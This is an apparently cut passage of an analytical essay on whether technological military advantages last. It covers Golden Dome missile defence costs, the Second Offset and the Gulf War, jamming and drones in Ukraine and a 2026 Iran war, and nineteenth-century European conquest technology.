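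On 27 January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system to protect the country from ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, including those of Russia and China. He first called it Iron Dome for America, after an Israeli system, and then Golden Dome. In May he said it would take three years, cost $175 billion and stop "close to 100%" of the missiles (The Spokesman-Review, *Defense panels still not clear on Golden Dome's attributes*). He also promised to end the missile threat "forever" (Moric 2025, *Dome of Delusion*).

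The Pentagon has kept Golden Dome's design secret, even from many of the lawmakers who oversee it. So the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for Congress, had to invent a system that would meet Trump's order, which requires interceptors in orbit to hit missiles in their boost phase. CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) describes four layers of interceptors: one in space, two on the surface that cover wide areas, and one that protects individual regions. Satellites that track missiles support all four.

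| Estimate | Date | Cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | May 2025 | $175 billion | Complete system in three years |
| CBO | 2025 | Up to $542 billion | Space-based parts only, over 20 years |
| Pentagon | April 2026 | $185 billion | Planned system, design undisclosed |
| CBO | May 2026 | $1.2 trillion | Its own version of the system, over 20 years |
| CBO, without space interceptors | May 2026 | $448 billion | The remaining layers, over 20 years |

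General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, dismissed the $1.2 trillion figure because CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. He may be right, since CBO did not have his plans. If so, his system is probably much smaller than the one Trump promised. Even CBO's version could engage only ten missiles at a time in the boost phase, and CBO says a large Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

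### Why interceptors in orbit need so many satellites

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes and spends only a small part of that time within reach of any given launch site. The defender therefore needs hundreds of satellites to keep one interceptor in range. The number depends mainly on how long the enemy missile's engines burn.

The American Physical Society compares two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170. Against the Hwasong-15, the defender could fire 65 seconds after launch and would have to hit the missile by 285 seconds, which leaves 220 seconds for the interceptor's flight. The Hwasong-18 leaves only 120. An interceptor that takes 40 seconds to reach 4 km per second can travel about 800 km in 220 seconds and 400 km in 120. Halving its reach cuts the area it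 covers to a quarter, so the defender needs four times as many satellites.

| | One missile, no time to decide | One missile, 30 seconds to decide | Ten missiles, no time to decide | Ten missiles, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These minimum numbers of interceptors assume that every interceptor works and that the defender does not protect Alaska or the northernmost cities of the other states. "No time to decide" means that the system fires almost automatically, with nobody checking whether the launch is a test or a satellite launch. Stopping ten missiles takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one because the attacker can launch them together from one place, while most of the defender's satellites are over other parts of the world.

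Launch prices have fallen by a factor of about 20 since the 1980s, and supporters argue that this has changed the economics. But TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes CBO's finding that launches would account for less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer. That finding assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, well below today's. Most of the money would go on the satellites, at $22 million each. Air drag would bring them down after about five years, so the United States would have to buy about 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years.

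Supporters' best hope is to mass-produce interceptors as cheaply as SpaceX builds and launches its Starlink satellites, for about $3 million per tonne. At that price, the 5,500 interceptors needed against ten Hwasong-15s would cost about $10 billion, compared with the American Physical Society's estimate of $100 billion to $180 billion. No Pentagon programme has cut costs by nearly that much, and an interceptor needs sensors and rocket motors that a communications satellite does not. Even if interceptors became that cheap, each additional missile would cost the attacker about $20 million and the defender about $1 billion to counter. An attacker could also open a gap in the defence by shooting down some of the interceptors in orbit.

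Guetlein has told Congress that he does not know whether he can build space interceptors affordably in large numbers, and that he will not produce them if he cannot, according to MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years*. The Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies for prototype interceptors and hopes to demonstrate one by 2028. The expected completion date for the whole system has slipped to 2035.

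Golden Dome was short of money by the second half of 2026. Congress had provided roughly $25 billion, and by August the programme had committed 90 per cent of its funding, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). Guetlein warned that month that the programme would probably end if Congress did not approve more money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. Congress had still not approved the 2027 funding in early October, according to the Bureaucracy Times blog post *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026).

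### What a partial defence is good for

A missile defence that stops only some missiles can still be useful against a small arsenal. North Korea probably has a few dozen ICBMs at most, and its leaders could not be sure that one or two would get through. This doubt would weaken any attempt to frighten the United States out of defending South Korea. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative research institute, also wants protection against small attacks by stronger countries trying to influence American decisions. Russia might fire one or two missiles as a warning, but would be much less likely to fire fifty, because that would look like the start of an all-out war.

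Defences also make an attack harder to plan. An attacker trying to destroy 400 missile silos in one strike cannot predict which warheads will get through, and so has to send extra warheads to every silo. This is a good argument for defending silos, as Safeguard did.

The few dozen Soviet interceptors around Moscow made it more expensive for Britain, a small nuclear power, to maintain its deterrent, but they gave the Soviets no control over Britain. Britain worried that its submarine missiles might no longer reach the city, so it spent about £1 billion in the 1970s and early 1980s on Chevaline, a system of decoys and hardened warheads. Its missiles remained a credible threat to Moscow.

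Supporters now also cite Israel's defence against Iranian missiles. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and the American Physical Society estimates that Israel and the United States intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. In June 2025 Israel's armed forces claimed to have stopped about 86 per cent of several hundred more. These results show that hitting a missile with another missile is practical, which some critics of SDI doubted.

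The interceptions of Iran's missiles are much weaker evidence about defence against ICBMs. Iran's missiles travelled about 1,000 km at around 3 km per second, while an ICBM warhead covers ten times the distance at more than 7 km per second. Many of the Israeli and American interceptors also work inside the atmosphere, where air slows light decoys more than warheads. Israel's Iron Dome is even less comparable, because it shoots at short-range rockets moving at about 1 km per second. The greatest difference is how many missiles a defence can acceptably let through. Stopping 80 per cent of 60 missiles would be a fine result if they carried ordinary explosives, but if they carried nuclear weapons, there would still be 12 nuclear explosions.

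### How Russia and China responded

In March 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. Each avoids the defences in a different way:

- Avangard is a glider that separates from a rocket and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere, too low for midcourse interceptors.
- Poseidon is a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would attack coastal cities.
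- Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take a long, low route around radars.
- Sarmat is a large ICBM that can carry many warheads and decoys.

Avangard grew out of a glider that Soviet engineers began developing in the 1980s in response to SDI, and Russia declared it operational in December 2019. Russia says that Burevestnik flew 14,000 km in a test in October 2025. Sarmat has had serious failures in testing. Russia's existing missiles could already get past the 44 American interceptors, so these weapons are a precaution against a much better American defence in the future.

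China had more reason to worry because its arsenal was smaller. It has built hundreds of new missile silos, and in 2021 it reportedly tested a glider that travelled partway around the world in orbit. American missile defence is probably only one of its motives, since more silos would also help its missiles survive a first strike. In May 2025 Russia and China jointly called Golden Dome deeply destabilising.

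The two governments have reason to fear even a poor defence, because it would work much better after an American first strike. Suppose a surprise attack destroyed 190 of a country's 200 warheads. A defence with 40 interceptors would be nearly useless against all 200, but on the simple assumptions above it would have about a two in three chance of stopping all of the remaining ten. Few American presidents would accept a one in three chance of losing at least one city, but a cautious rival has to plan for a reckless president and for better interceptors. Because building more missiles takes years, the rival has to start long before the defence works. CBO expects that Russia and China could overwhelm even the $1.2 trillion system it analysed with the missiles they already have, though they might build more to make sure.

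## Precision weapons and American conventional superiority since the 1970s

Missile defence never freed the United States from the threat of nuclear retaliation, but in conventional (non-nuclear) war American forces did pull far ahead of everyone else. They linked long-range sensors to weapons that could steer themselves into their targets. The lead became obvious in early 1991, when an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks and lost very few soldiers. Many American officers took that campaign as a preview of future wars.

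### The Second Offset

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal was about as strong as the American one. The United States had long relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to make up for its smaller armies, a policy that Pentagon officials later called the First Offset. The policy became less believable once the Soviets could respond with similar weapons, and many West Germans disliked a plan to defend their country by using nuclear weapons on its territory.

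Harold Brown, the defense secretary from 1977 to 1981, and William Perry, his head of research, tried to offset the Soviet advantage in numbers with better technology. The effort became known as the Second Offset, and its full benefit took most of 20 years to arrive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset*. Perry told Congress that he wanted American forces to see every important target on the battlefield, "to make a direct hit on any target we can see", and to destroy whatever they hit, according to the same article.

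Direct hits had been very rare. In a speech of 2016, the Department of War's *Mitchell Institute 25 Year Desert Storm Anniversary*, the deputy defense secretary, Robert Work, said that American bombs dropped on Europe in 1944 had a typical error of 3,500 feet, meaning that half of them landed farther than that from the aiming point. If bombs scatter evenly around the aiming point, the chance that one lands within a distance r is

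1 − 2^(−(r/C)²),

where C is the typical error. Suppose a bomb has to land within 35 feet of a bridge to bring it down. With a typical error of 3,500 feet, the chance is about one in 14,000, and a commander needs 10,000 bombs for an even chance of a single hit. With a typical error of 35 feet, he needs one bomb. Making a weapon a hundred times more accurate therefore does the work of 10,000 times as many bombs.

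American aircraft used about 10,000 guided weapons over Vietnam in 1972, many of them bombs that followed a reflected laser beam. Brown and Perry also backed stealth, the use of shapes and materials that make an aircraft reflect very little radar energy. Perry himself had to supervise the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, because some air force officers doubted it would work and wanted the money for ordinary fighters.

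### How Assault Breaker worked

In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Assault Breaker to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany. Soviet armies planned to attack in successive waves, or echelons, with the later ones pouring through any gap that the first had opened. The aim was to destroy those later waves before they reached the front, as War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy* explains. An attack had four steps:

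1. An aircraft behind NATO's lines used radar to find vehicles moving far beyond the front.
2. It sent the radar data to a ground station, where staff combined them with other reports and chose a target.
3. A missile flew towards the place where the vehicles would be when it arrived.
4. Above the column, the missile released many small bombs, each with a sensor to guide it to a tank.

The network mattered as much as the missile because tanks move. A column travelling at 20 km per hour covers 10 km in half an hour, so a missile aimed at its position from half an hour earlier would miss.

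Several trials of the Assault Breaker programme went wrong, but in the last one its small bombs hit all five tanks. The tanks were parked, and nobody was trying to jam the radar. The programme cost a little more than $200 million. The armed forces never fielded it as one combined weapon, but turned its parts into separate systems. These included a long-range army missile called ATACMS and JSTARS, a radar aircraft that DARPA's *Assault Breaker* lists among the results.

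Precision weapons impressed the Soviet general staff more than they impressed many American officers. Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, command posts and long-range weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". In 1984 the chief of the general staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, wrote that this technology could make conventional weapons at least ten times more destructive and nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction, according to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*. Soviet writers called this change a revolution in military affairs. Adamsky's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* finds that the Americans had much better equipment but the Soviets understood its significance sooner, and that the Pentagon took almost a decade to adopt the Soviet view.

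### The Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks from January 1991, then defeated them in a 100-hour ground campaign. Only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that coalition aircraft used were guided, although television briefings showed almost only guided ones.

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, puts the coalition's dead at 240 out of 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's death rate in the 1967 war. The United States had 147 killed in action, according to American Heritage. Nobody counted the Iraqi dead. An early American estimate was 100,000 soldiers, but most later studies put the number nearer 20,000 to 25,000. The corps that did the heaviest fighting destroyed as many as 1,350 Iraqi tanks and lost at most 36 armoured vehicles of all kinds to enemy fire. Every published forecast had overestimated coalition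 casualties, the closest by a factor of three and most by more than a factor of ten.

American generals believed the Gulf War had revealed how future wars would be fought, according to *A Less than Splendid Little War* (The Wilson Quarterly). Success in Bosnia and Kosovo later in the decade strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve most of its aims through air power (Malkasian, *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*). In 1995 Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, told a Senate committee that long-range precision weapons would come to dominate much of warfare (*Signs of a Revolution*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

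Marshall did not expect the United States to keep such weapons to itself. In 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to judge whether the Soviet theorists were right. Krepinevich finished the study in July 1992 and later published it as *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002). He agreed that a revolution had begun, but compared the American position to the atomic monopoly of the late 1940s and called a long-term monopoly "impractical". He thought that China, Russia or France might compete fully within twenty years, and that countries too poor to compete would look for countermeasures. He argued that a lead in any single technology would soon disappear, and that skill at connecting many systems would be hardest for rivals to copy.

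This forecast was much better than Douhet's or Groves's. Krepinevich also noticed how much Iraq had helped by not interfering during the nearly six months the United States needed to connect its systems before the fighting began.

### Biddle's explanation

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, thought American technology only partly explained the result of the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them fought back. US Marines with tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the army's heat-detecting sights and modern armour, lost fewer tanks than the army did. In exercises in California, American units with the latest tanks usually lost to a well-trained force simulating an enemy with Soviet tanks.

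Biddle argued that advanced weapons had made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. The elite Republican Guard piled loose sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert and did not stop modern shells. The Guard's outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. After weeks of air attack, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, so many of their tanks were empty when the American tanks arrived.

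He tested the idea with a detailed computer model of one battle, fought on 26 February 1991 along a map line called 73 Easting. In the real battle, the American force had 68 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The model's users could remove the Americans' heat-detecting sights or control of the air, and could correct the Iraqis' mistakes.

| American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost in the model |
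|---|---|---|
| Sights and air control | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| Sights and air control | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Sights and air control | No warning only | 5 |
| Sights and air control | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Air control only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Air control only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

American technology was so strong that the Iraqis would have had to correct both mistakes to do serious damage. If they had, the Americans would have lost most of their force. American sights could not detect tanks hidden below ground level until the two sides were close. American skill mattered too. In the model, the attackers' losses rose to more than 25 when they arrived in a straggling column.

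Technology still matters in Biddle's account. In the last row of the table, the same badly led Iraqis destroy 40 vehicles when the Americans lack both advantages. The model covers one battle in open desert, and we can learn little from it about the air war. But it gives good reason to doubt that the United States would have won with so few losses against a competent army, and it means that an opponent can remove much of a technological advantage by training and digging in.

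Chinese military writers drew the more popular lesson from the Gulf War. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), they concluded that China needed high technology and armed services that could fight together, and they paid much less attention to the skill of the troops.

### Iraq and Afghanistan

The United States was even stronger when it invaded Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. The Taliban abandoned Kabul five weeks after the bombing began, and American troops reached the centre of Baghdad in three weeks. By then about two-thirds of the munitions that American and allied aircraft dropped were guided.

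Neither victory produced a government that could control the country without American troops. In Iraq, insurgents fought the occupation for years, and about 4,500 American service members had died by the time the troops left in 2011. In Afghanistan, about 2,400 died over twenty years, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021 while the Americans were still leaving.

Perry's formula began with seeing the target, and insurgents were hard to identify. A tank in a desert is easy to recognise, but a man who buries a bomb beside a road at night looks like any other villager in the morning. Insurgents could also wait, and some had refuges across a border that American troops could not cross in force. Precision weapons killed many insurgent leaders, but they could not police a town or make a government popular. Krepinevich had warned of much of this in 1992, when he described a "Streetfighter State"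 that would put its forces among civilians, accept heavy losses and prolong the war until the American public tired of it.

### Missiles aimed at bases and carriers

China, by contrast, wanted to keep American forces away from its coast altogether. In March 1996, after Chinese missile tests near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area, and China could do little to stop them. China then built large numbers of accurate missiles that could hit the airfields and ships from which the Americans would have to fight. Strategists call these anti-access weapons.

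The best known is the DF-21D, a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 km that China designed to hit ships and began to deploy around 2010. Its successor, the DF-26, can reach the American bases on Guam. American carrier fighters can attack targets up to about 1,000 km away without refuelling, so a carrier that stays out of the missiles' range cannot easily use its aircraft. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had about 1,300 medium-range and 500 intermediate-range missiles, most of them meant for targets on land.

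China copied the idea of a reconnaissance-strike complex and used it to make American bases and carriers less useful. It did not need to match the United States worldwide, because denying an enemy the use of a stretch of sea is much easier than controlling it. But China's system depends on the same steps as Assault Breaker. A DF-21D takes about 12 minutes to fly its full range, and a carrier at 30 knots moves 11 km in that time. Satellites, radars and command posts have to track the ship throughout, and the United States could jam, deceive or destroy them. China has never fired one of these missiles at an enemy ship.

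In speeches in 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel warned that rivals were eroding the American lead and called for a Third Offset. His deputy, Robert Work, wanted to build it on artificial intelligence and on machines that could act with less human control. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin, Evans and colleagues, 2021) follows the effort through panels, war games and new offices for buying commercial technology. The slogan remained in use after Hagel left office but had faded by 2018.

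The army's advantage also showed signs of decline. Around 2000, a calculator at its staff college rated an American tank battalion 63 per cent stronger than one with Soviet T-80s. By 2016, it rated American and Russian tank brigades about equal. Sam White of the Army War College, who reported these figures in War Room, admitted that the comparison was imperfect. He hoped that AI would give a longer lead because an enemy cannot easily take away knowledge. An enemy can still acquire the same knowledge, as the Soviets did with the atomic bomb.

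Work said in his Department of War speech that the Second Offset had given a "40-year advantage", counting from the experiments of the mid-1970s. The usable American lead was shorter. The United States proved it in 1991, and by 2014 its defense secretary no longer took it for granted against China and Russia. The lead lasted longer against weaker states, and it continues in the air.

### Jamming in Ukraine

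Laser-guided bombs often failed in 1991 because cloud or smoke blocked the beam. The US military therefore developed JDAM, a kit that uses signals from GPS navigation satellites to steer an ordinary bomb in any weather, as RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* recounts. Other weapons soon used GPS too, which gave opponents a single weakness to exploit. The satellites are about 20,000 km away and their signals are very faint, so a transmitter on the ground can drown them out.

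The United States gave Ukraine several of these weapons after Russia invaded in 2022, including Excalibur, an artillery shell that costs roughly $100,000. Excalibur's hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January 2023 to 6 per cent that August, according to Ukrainian figures on nearly 3,000 shells, which Kyiv Post cited from The New York Times. For an 80 per cent chance of at least one hit, a gunner would need two shells at the January rate and 26 at the August rate.

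The Washington Post, which obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in 2024, reported a similar fall but added that crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that observers did not see many of them land. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that it fell, since Ukrainian gunners stopped using the shell and the United States stopped sending it.

JDAM bombs did better, although they began missing by up to three-quarters of a mile within weeks of their arrival in February 2023. The Americans delivered an improved version in May. The Russians jammed harder over the summer, but the bombs still hit more than 60 per cent of the time for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, another air-dropped American bomb, reached their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow missile was also harder to jam because it can compare the ground below with a stored map. The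 Ukrainians sometimes used drones to destroy the jammers before firing rockets.

American forces would probably suffer less from jamming than Ukraine did, because they have a stronger air force and better electronic equipment. But Russia made expensive weapons less useful within months, without having to build anything like them. Ukrainian officials expected that within a year, whatever worked in 2024 would no longer work well.

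### Cheap drones and the war with Iran

Drones have made accurate weapons cheap. Iran's Shahed-136, a slow, propeller-driven aircraft that explodes when it hits its target, costs around $35,000 and can fly more than 1,500 km. In Ukraine, both sides build small attack drones in enormous numbers and constantly change them to get round each other's defences. Pusztaszeri and Harding call this cycle "blistering" in *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*.

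The United States faced these weapons on a large scale in 2026. It and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Their first twelve hours of bombing included almost 900 strikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Fox News' *US military is powerful enough to crush enemies*. President Trump said the war would take four or five weeks and would not be difficult (Mahnken, 2026, *The American Military's Coming Marathon*).

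The fighting stopped on 8 April. According to *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre in Foreign Affairs, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes and controlled the air, while Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones. Iran killed seven American service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. When Scharre wrote, in June, the Iranian government was still in power and still had a grip on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil normally passes.

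The fighting was nearly as one-sided as the 1991 Gulf War, but it did not make Iran surrender. The strikes killed Iran's leader on the first day, which is about as close as anyone has come to the quick victory from the air that Douhet promised, but Iran's government carried on.

Defending against the drones was also expensive. At $35,000 each, 4,400 drones would cost about $150 million, roughly the price of 40 interceptors for the American Patriot system. The United States would need about three years to replace the Patriot missiles it used in five weeks, according to Annahar's *From Ukraine to Iran*. In an essay quoted in Outside the Beltway's *What the Iran War Has Taught Us*, Eliot Cohen, a historian of strategy, wrote that the war had consumed more than a quarter of the American stock of certain key weapons. Semafor reported that the Pentagon moved some of its scarce weapons out of Asia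 to meet the demand, which left less to deter China. Cheaper defences exist, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* recommends investing in Ukraine's interceptor drones.

Scharre argues that American dominance is "waning" because the United States will not have the lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and guided weapons. The war supports his argument about drones but provides little evidence about AI. Caitlin Talmadge and Mara Karlin, in Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026), draw the narrower, more defensible conclusion that the United States can no longer assume its forward bases and ships are safe. Iran hit hundreds of American military targets in the region, and China and Russia have much better missiles than Iran.

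### Where the United States still leads

Stealth is still a large American advantage, although China now has its own stealth fighter. In June 2025 American bombers dropped fourteen of the heaviest guided bombs in existence on Iranian nuclear sites and returned without losing an aircraft. Israel had already destroyed much of Iran's air defence by then, so the raid was not a full test of stealth. Stealth has never made aircraft invulnerable. In 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a missile designed around 1960.

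The American advantage in submarines is probably safer than the one in carriers. Missiles that threaten carriers are useless against a submarine that nobody can find, and American nuclear submarines are quieter than most Chinese ones and have more experienced crews.

Krepinevich's point about integration has also held up well. Russia had thousands of guided missiles in 2022 and a far larger air force than Ukraine, but it failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences in the first weeks, when it had its best chance. American and Israeli aircraft destroyed Iran's air defences within days.

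The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, tried to estimate how much these strengths would help against China. For a 2023 study, it ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. American submarines and long-range missiles sank much of the invasion fleet. Taiwan survived in most of the games, but the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers in the first few weeks.

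## Industrial weapons and European rule over weaker societies

European rule in the nineteenth century is the strongest historical case that a gap in technology can bring long domination. European states governed the people they defeated, in some places for more than a century, while the United States, with a similar lead in weapons, won nearly every battle in Iraq and Afghanistan but could not govern. The economic historian Philip Hoffman writes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that Europeans held 35 per cent of the globe in 1800 and 84 per cent by 1914. The second figure includes former colonies such as the United States, so it overstates how much Europe ruled at any one time, but the growth was still very large.

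### Gunboats, quinine, rifles and cables

Historians had mostly explained this expansion by political rivalry or the search for markets, and some denied that technology made any difference, according to *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of a 1979 article by the historian Daniel Headrick. Headrick (1981), in *The Tools of Empire*, argued that the motives were old and that new technology made it cheap to act on them. Several inventions had to work together:

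- Steamboats with iron hulls and shallow drafts could carry guns up rivers against the current, far beyond the reach of sailing warships.
- Quinine, a drug from the bark of a South American tree, kept malaria from killing the crews. In Sierra Leone between 1817 and 1836, disease killed almost half of the British garrison every year. In 1854 a steamboat expedition up the Niger took quinine daily, and none of its Europeans died.
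- Breech-loading rifles, which armies adopted from the 1860s, let a soldier fire six or more aimed shots a minute while lying down. A man with a musket had to stand up to load it, and managed two or three. The Maxim machine gun of 1884 could fire about 600.
- The telegraph let a government send reinforcements before a small garrison lost. A message from England to India and its reply had once taken up to two years, as LibreTexts' *Technology* notes. By the 1870s both could arrive on the same day.

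None of the inventions on the list would have done much without the others. A gunboat on the Niger was useless if its crew were dying of malaria, and quinine did not help explorers to defeat an army. *AI and International Security*, a paper by OpenAI researchers (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), cites Headrick on this point while arguing that general technological advances have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

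### The First Opium War

In 1839 Chinese officials destroyed more than 1,000 tons of opium belonging to British merchants, and Britain went to war. The next year it sent 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 soldiers. By 1842 it had about 12,000 soldiers in China, many of them Indian, and 7,000 sailors. The Chinese army officially had about 800,000 men, but they were scattered across the empire and mostly had matchlock muskets, bows and spears.

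The East India Company's iron steamer *Nemesis* drew only about six feet of water and carried two heavy guns. On 7 January 1841 it helped destroy 11 war junks near Canton, one of which blew up when a rocket hit it. The day's fighting killed nearly 300 Chinese and no British. In the summer of 1842 steamers towed the sailing warships about 200 miles up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river meets the Grand Canal, which carried much of Beijing's grain. The emperor's government soon asked for peace terms.

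Britain lost about 70 men in battle, while perhaps 20,000 Chinese were killed or wounded. Disease killed far more British troops than the Chinese army did, including more than 400 on the island of Zhoushan in the second half of 1840.

China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars. These were large concessions, but Britain never tried to govern China. It fought another war from 1856 to 1860 to get more trading rights.

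### Omdurman

The battle of Omdurman, on 2 September 1898, was even more one-sided. General Herbert Kitchener led 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers against the Islamic state that had ruled Sudan since 1885. He had 44 field guns, 20 machine guns and ten gunboats on the Nile. About 50,000 of the state's soldiers attacked across an open plain in daylight. Few of those in the first charge came within 300 yards of Kitchener's line. Between 10,000 and 12,000 of the attackers died that morning, while Kitchener lost 48 men. Of those 48, 21 were from a British cavalry regiment that charged with lances and swords.

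Getting the army to Omdurman was harder than winning the battle there. Kitchener's engineers built a railway across the Nubian desert and brought up some of the gunboats in pieces. Winston Churchill, who fought in the campaign, recorded in *The River War* (1899) that it cost about £2.4 million, half of which was spent on railways.

Modern weapons had failed in Sudan before. In November 1883 a British officer, William Hicks, led about 10,000 Egyptian troops into the Sudanese interior with rifles, artillery and machine guns. They ran short of water, and the Sudanese surrounded them and killed all but a few hundred. Kitchener had better weapons than Hicks, but he also had better troops, secure supplies and an opponent who charged him in daylight instead of attacking at night. Biddle found that in Iraq in 1991, too, superior weapons were most deadly against an army that made mistakes.

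### Why the losers could not copy the weapons

A village blacksmith could repair a flintlock musket and sometimes make one, but breech-loaders needed steel parts with fine tolerances and a constant supply of metal cartridges. Samori Touré, who fought the French in West Africa from 1882 to 1898, had hundreds of smiths copy French repeating rifles. The smiths reportedly made about a dozen rifles a week and no more than 300 cartridges a day, about as many as a Maxim gun could fire in half a minute.

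A state without factories could buy weapons if it had money, but few such states had tax systems like Europe's. In the 1780s, before industry had made either country rich, France spent over 7 per cent of its national output on war and Britain 12 per cent, according to Arab News. Egypt tried to industrialise on borrowed money but went bankrupt in 1876, and Britain occupied it six years later.

Europeans sometimes deliberately stopped other societies from copying their weapons and armies. Muhammad Ali, Egypt's ruler, had built arms factories and a European-style army that nearly overthrew the Ottoman sultan. In 1841 the European powers made him cut the army to 18,000 men.

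The most ambitious attempt to keep modern firearms from weaker societies was the Brussels Act of 1890, a treaty against the African slave trade. It banned imports of firearms, "especially of rifles and improved weapons", between 20° north and 22° south, according to the text in The London Gazette. Colonial governments could still arm their own forces and license trustworthy individuals. Ordinary buyers could have only smoothbore flintlock muskets and common gunpowder, and nobody could sell even these in the slave-trading regions, according to the *General Act* in U.S. Statutes at Large. European armies had begun to discard flintlocks half a century earlier. The treaty's opening article lists arms control among the means of fighting the slave trade, alongside railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and fortified stations, which are nearly the same tools that Headrick credits with the conquest.

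The treaty's humanitarian purpose was partly genuine, because slave raiders did depend on guns. But the colonial powers wrote the treaty, and it also made African states easier to conquer. Traders had been selling guns in Africa for centuries before it, so it cannot explain the earlier conquests, and smuggling continued afterwards.

### Ethiopia and Japan

Ethiopia was inside the forbidden zone, but its emperor, Menelik II, had managed to join the treaty, according to a source cited in Wikipedia's *Brussels Conference Act of 1890*. He also benefited from rivalry among the Europeans. France and Russia let him have rifles to frustrate Italy, which had itself supplied thousands when it hoped to make him a client.

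In 1896 an Italian army tried to conquer Ethiopia. It advanced towards Adwa at night in separate columns, which lost touch with one another, and Emperor Menelik II's troops defeated them one at a time on 1 March. The figures below are estimates, except for Kitchener's losses.

| | Adwa, 1896 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| European-led army | 17,700 | 25,800 |
| African opponents | About 100,000 | About 50,000 |
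| Opponents' rifles | Perhaps 80,000 | Perhaps 15,000, with poor ammunition |
| Dead in the European-led army | 6,000 to 7,000 | 48 |
| Opponents' dead | 4,000 to 7,000 | 10,000 to 12,000 |

Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. Menelik had shown that an African state without an arms industry could defeat a European one if it could buy enough rifles and unite behind one commander. But buying weapons did not enable Ethiopia to keep up with advances in European weapons. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and took the capital in seven months. It held the country for only five years before British and Ethiopian forces drove it out.

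Japan went further and learned to make the weapons. American warships had forced it to open its ports in 1854, which CCCOnline's *Technology* cites as an example of "gunboat diplomacy". After a change of government in 1868, Japan introduced conscription and a national land tax, hired foreign engineers and sent students abroad. By the 1880s it was making its own infantry rifle. It defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905. British yards had built all four Japanese battleships at Tsushima, where Russia lost its fleet, but by then Japan had started building a battleship, the *Satsuma*, in a yard of its own.

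Japan needed about fifty years to catch up. It started with advantages that most of Africa lacked, including a large literate population, skilled metalworkers and officials who could collect taxes. Nobody seriously tried to stop it from buying arms, because Western governments were competing for its business and expected to gain more in China.

### Whether technology explains the conquests

Technology cannot be the whole explanation for Europe's expansion if much of it happened before the Industrial Revolution. Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, thinks that Europe was already ahead, because its kings had spent centuries in a kind of military tournament. His model has two rulers who might fight over a prize worth P. Each has to pay a fixed cost b to set up an army and a tax system. Each then chooses how many resources to commit, at a political cost of c₁ per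 unit for one ruler and c₂ for the other, where c₁ is not the larger. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of all the resources committed. Both rulers fight only if

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²,

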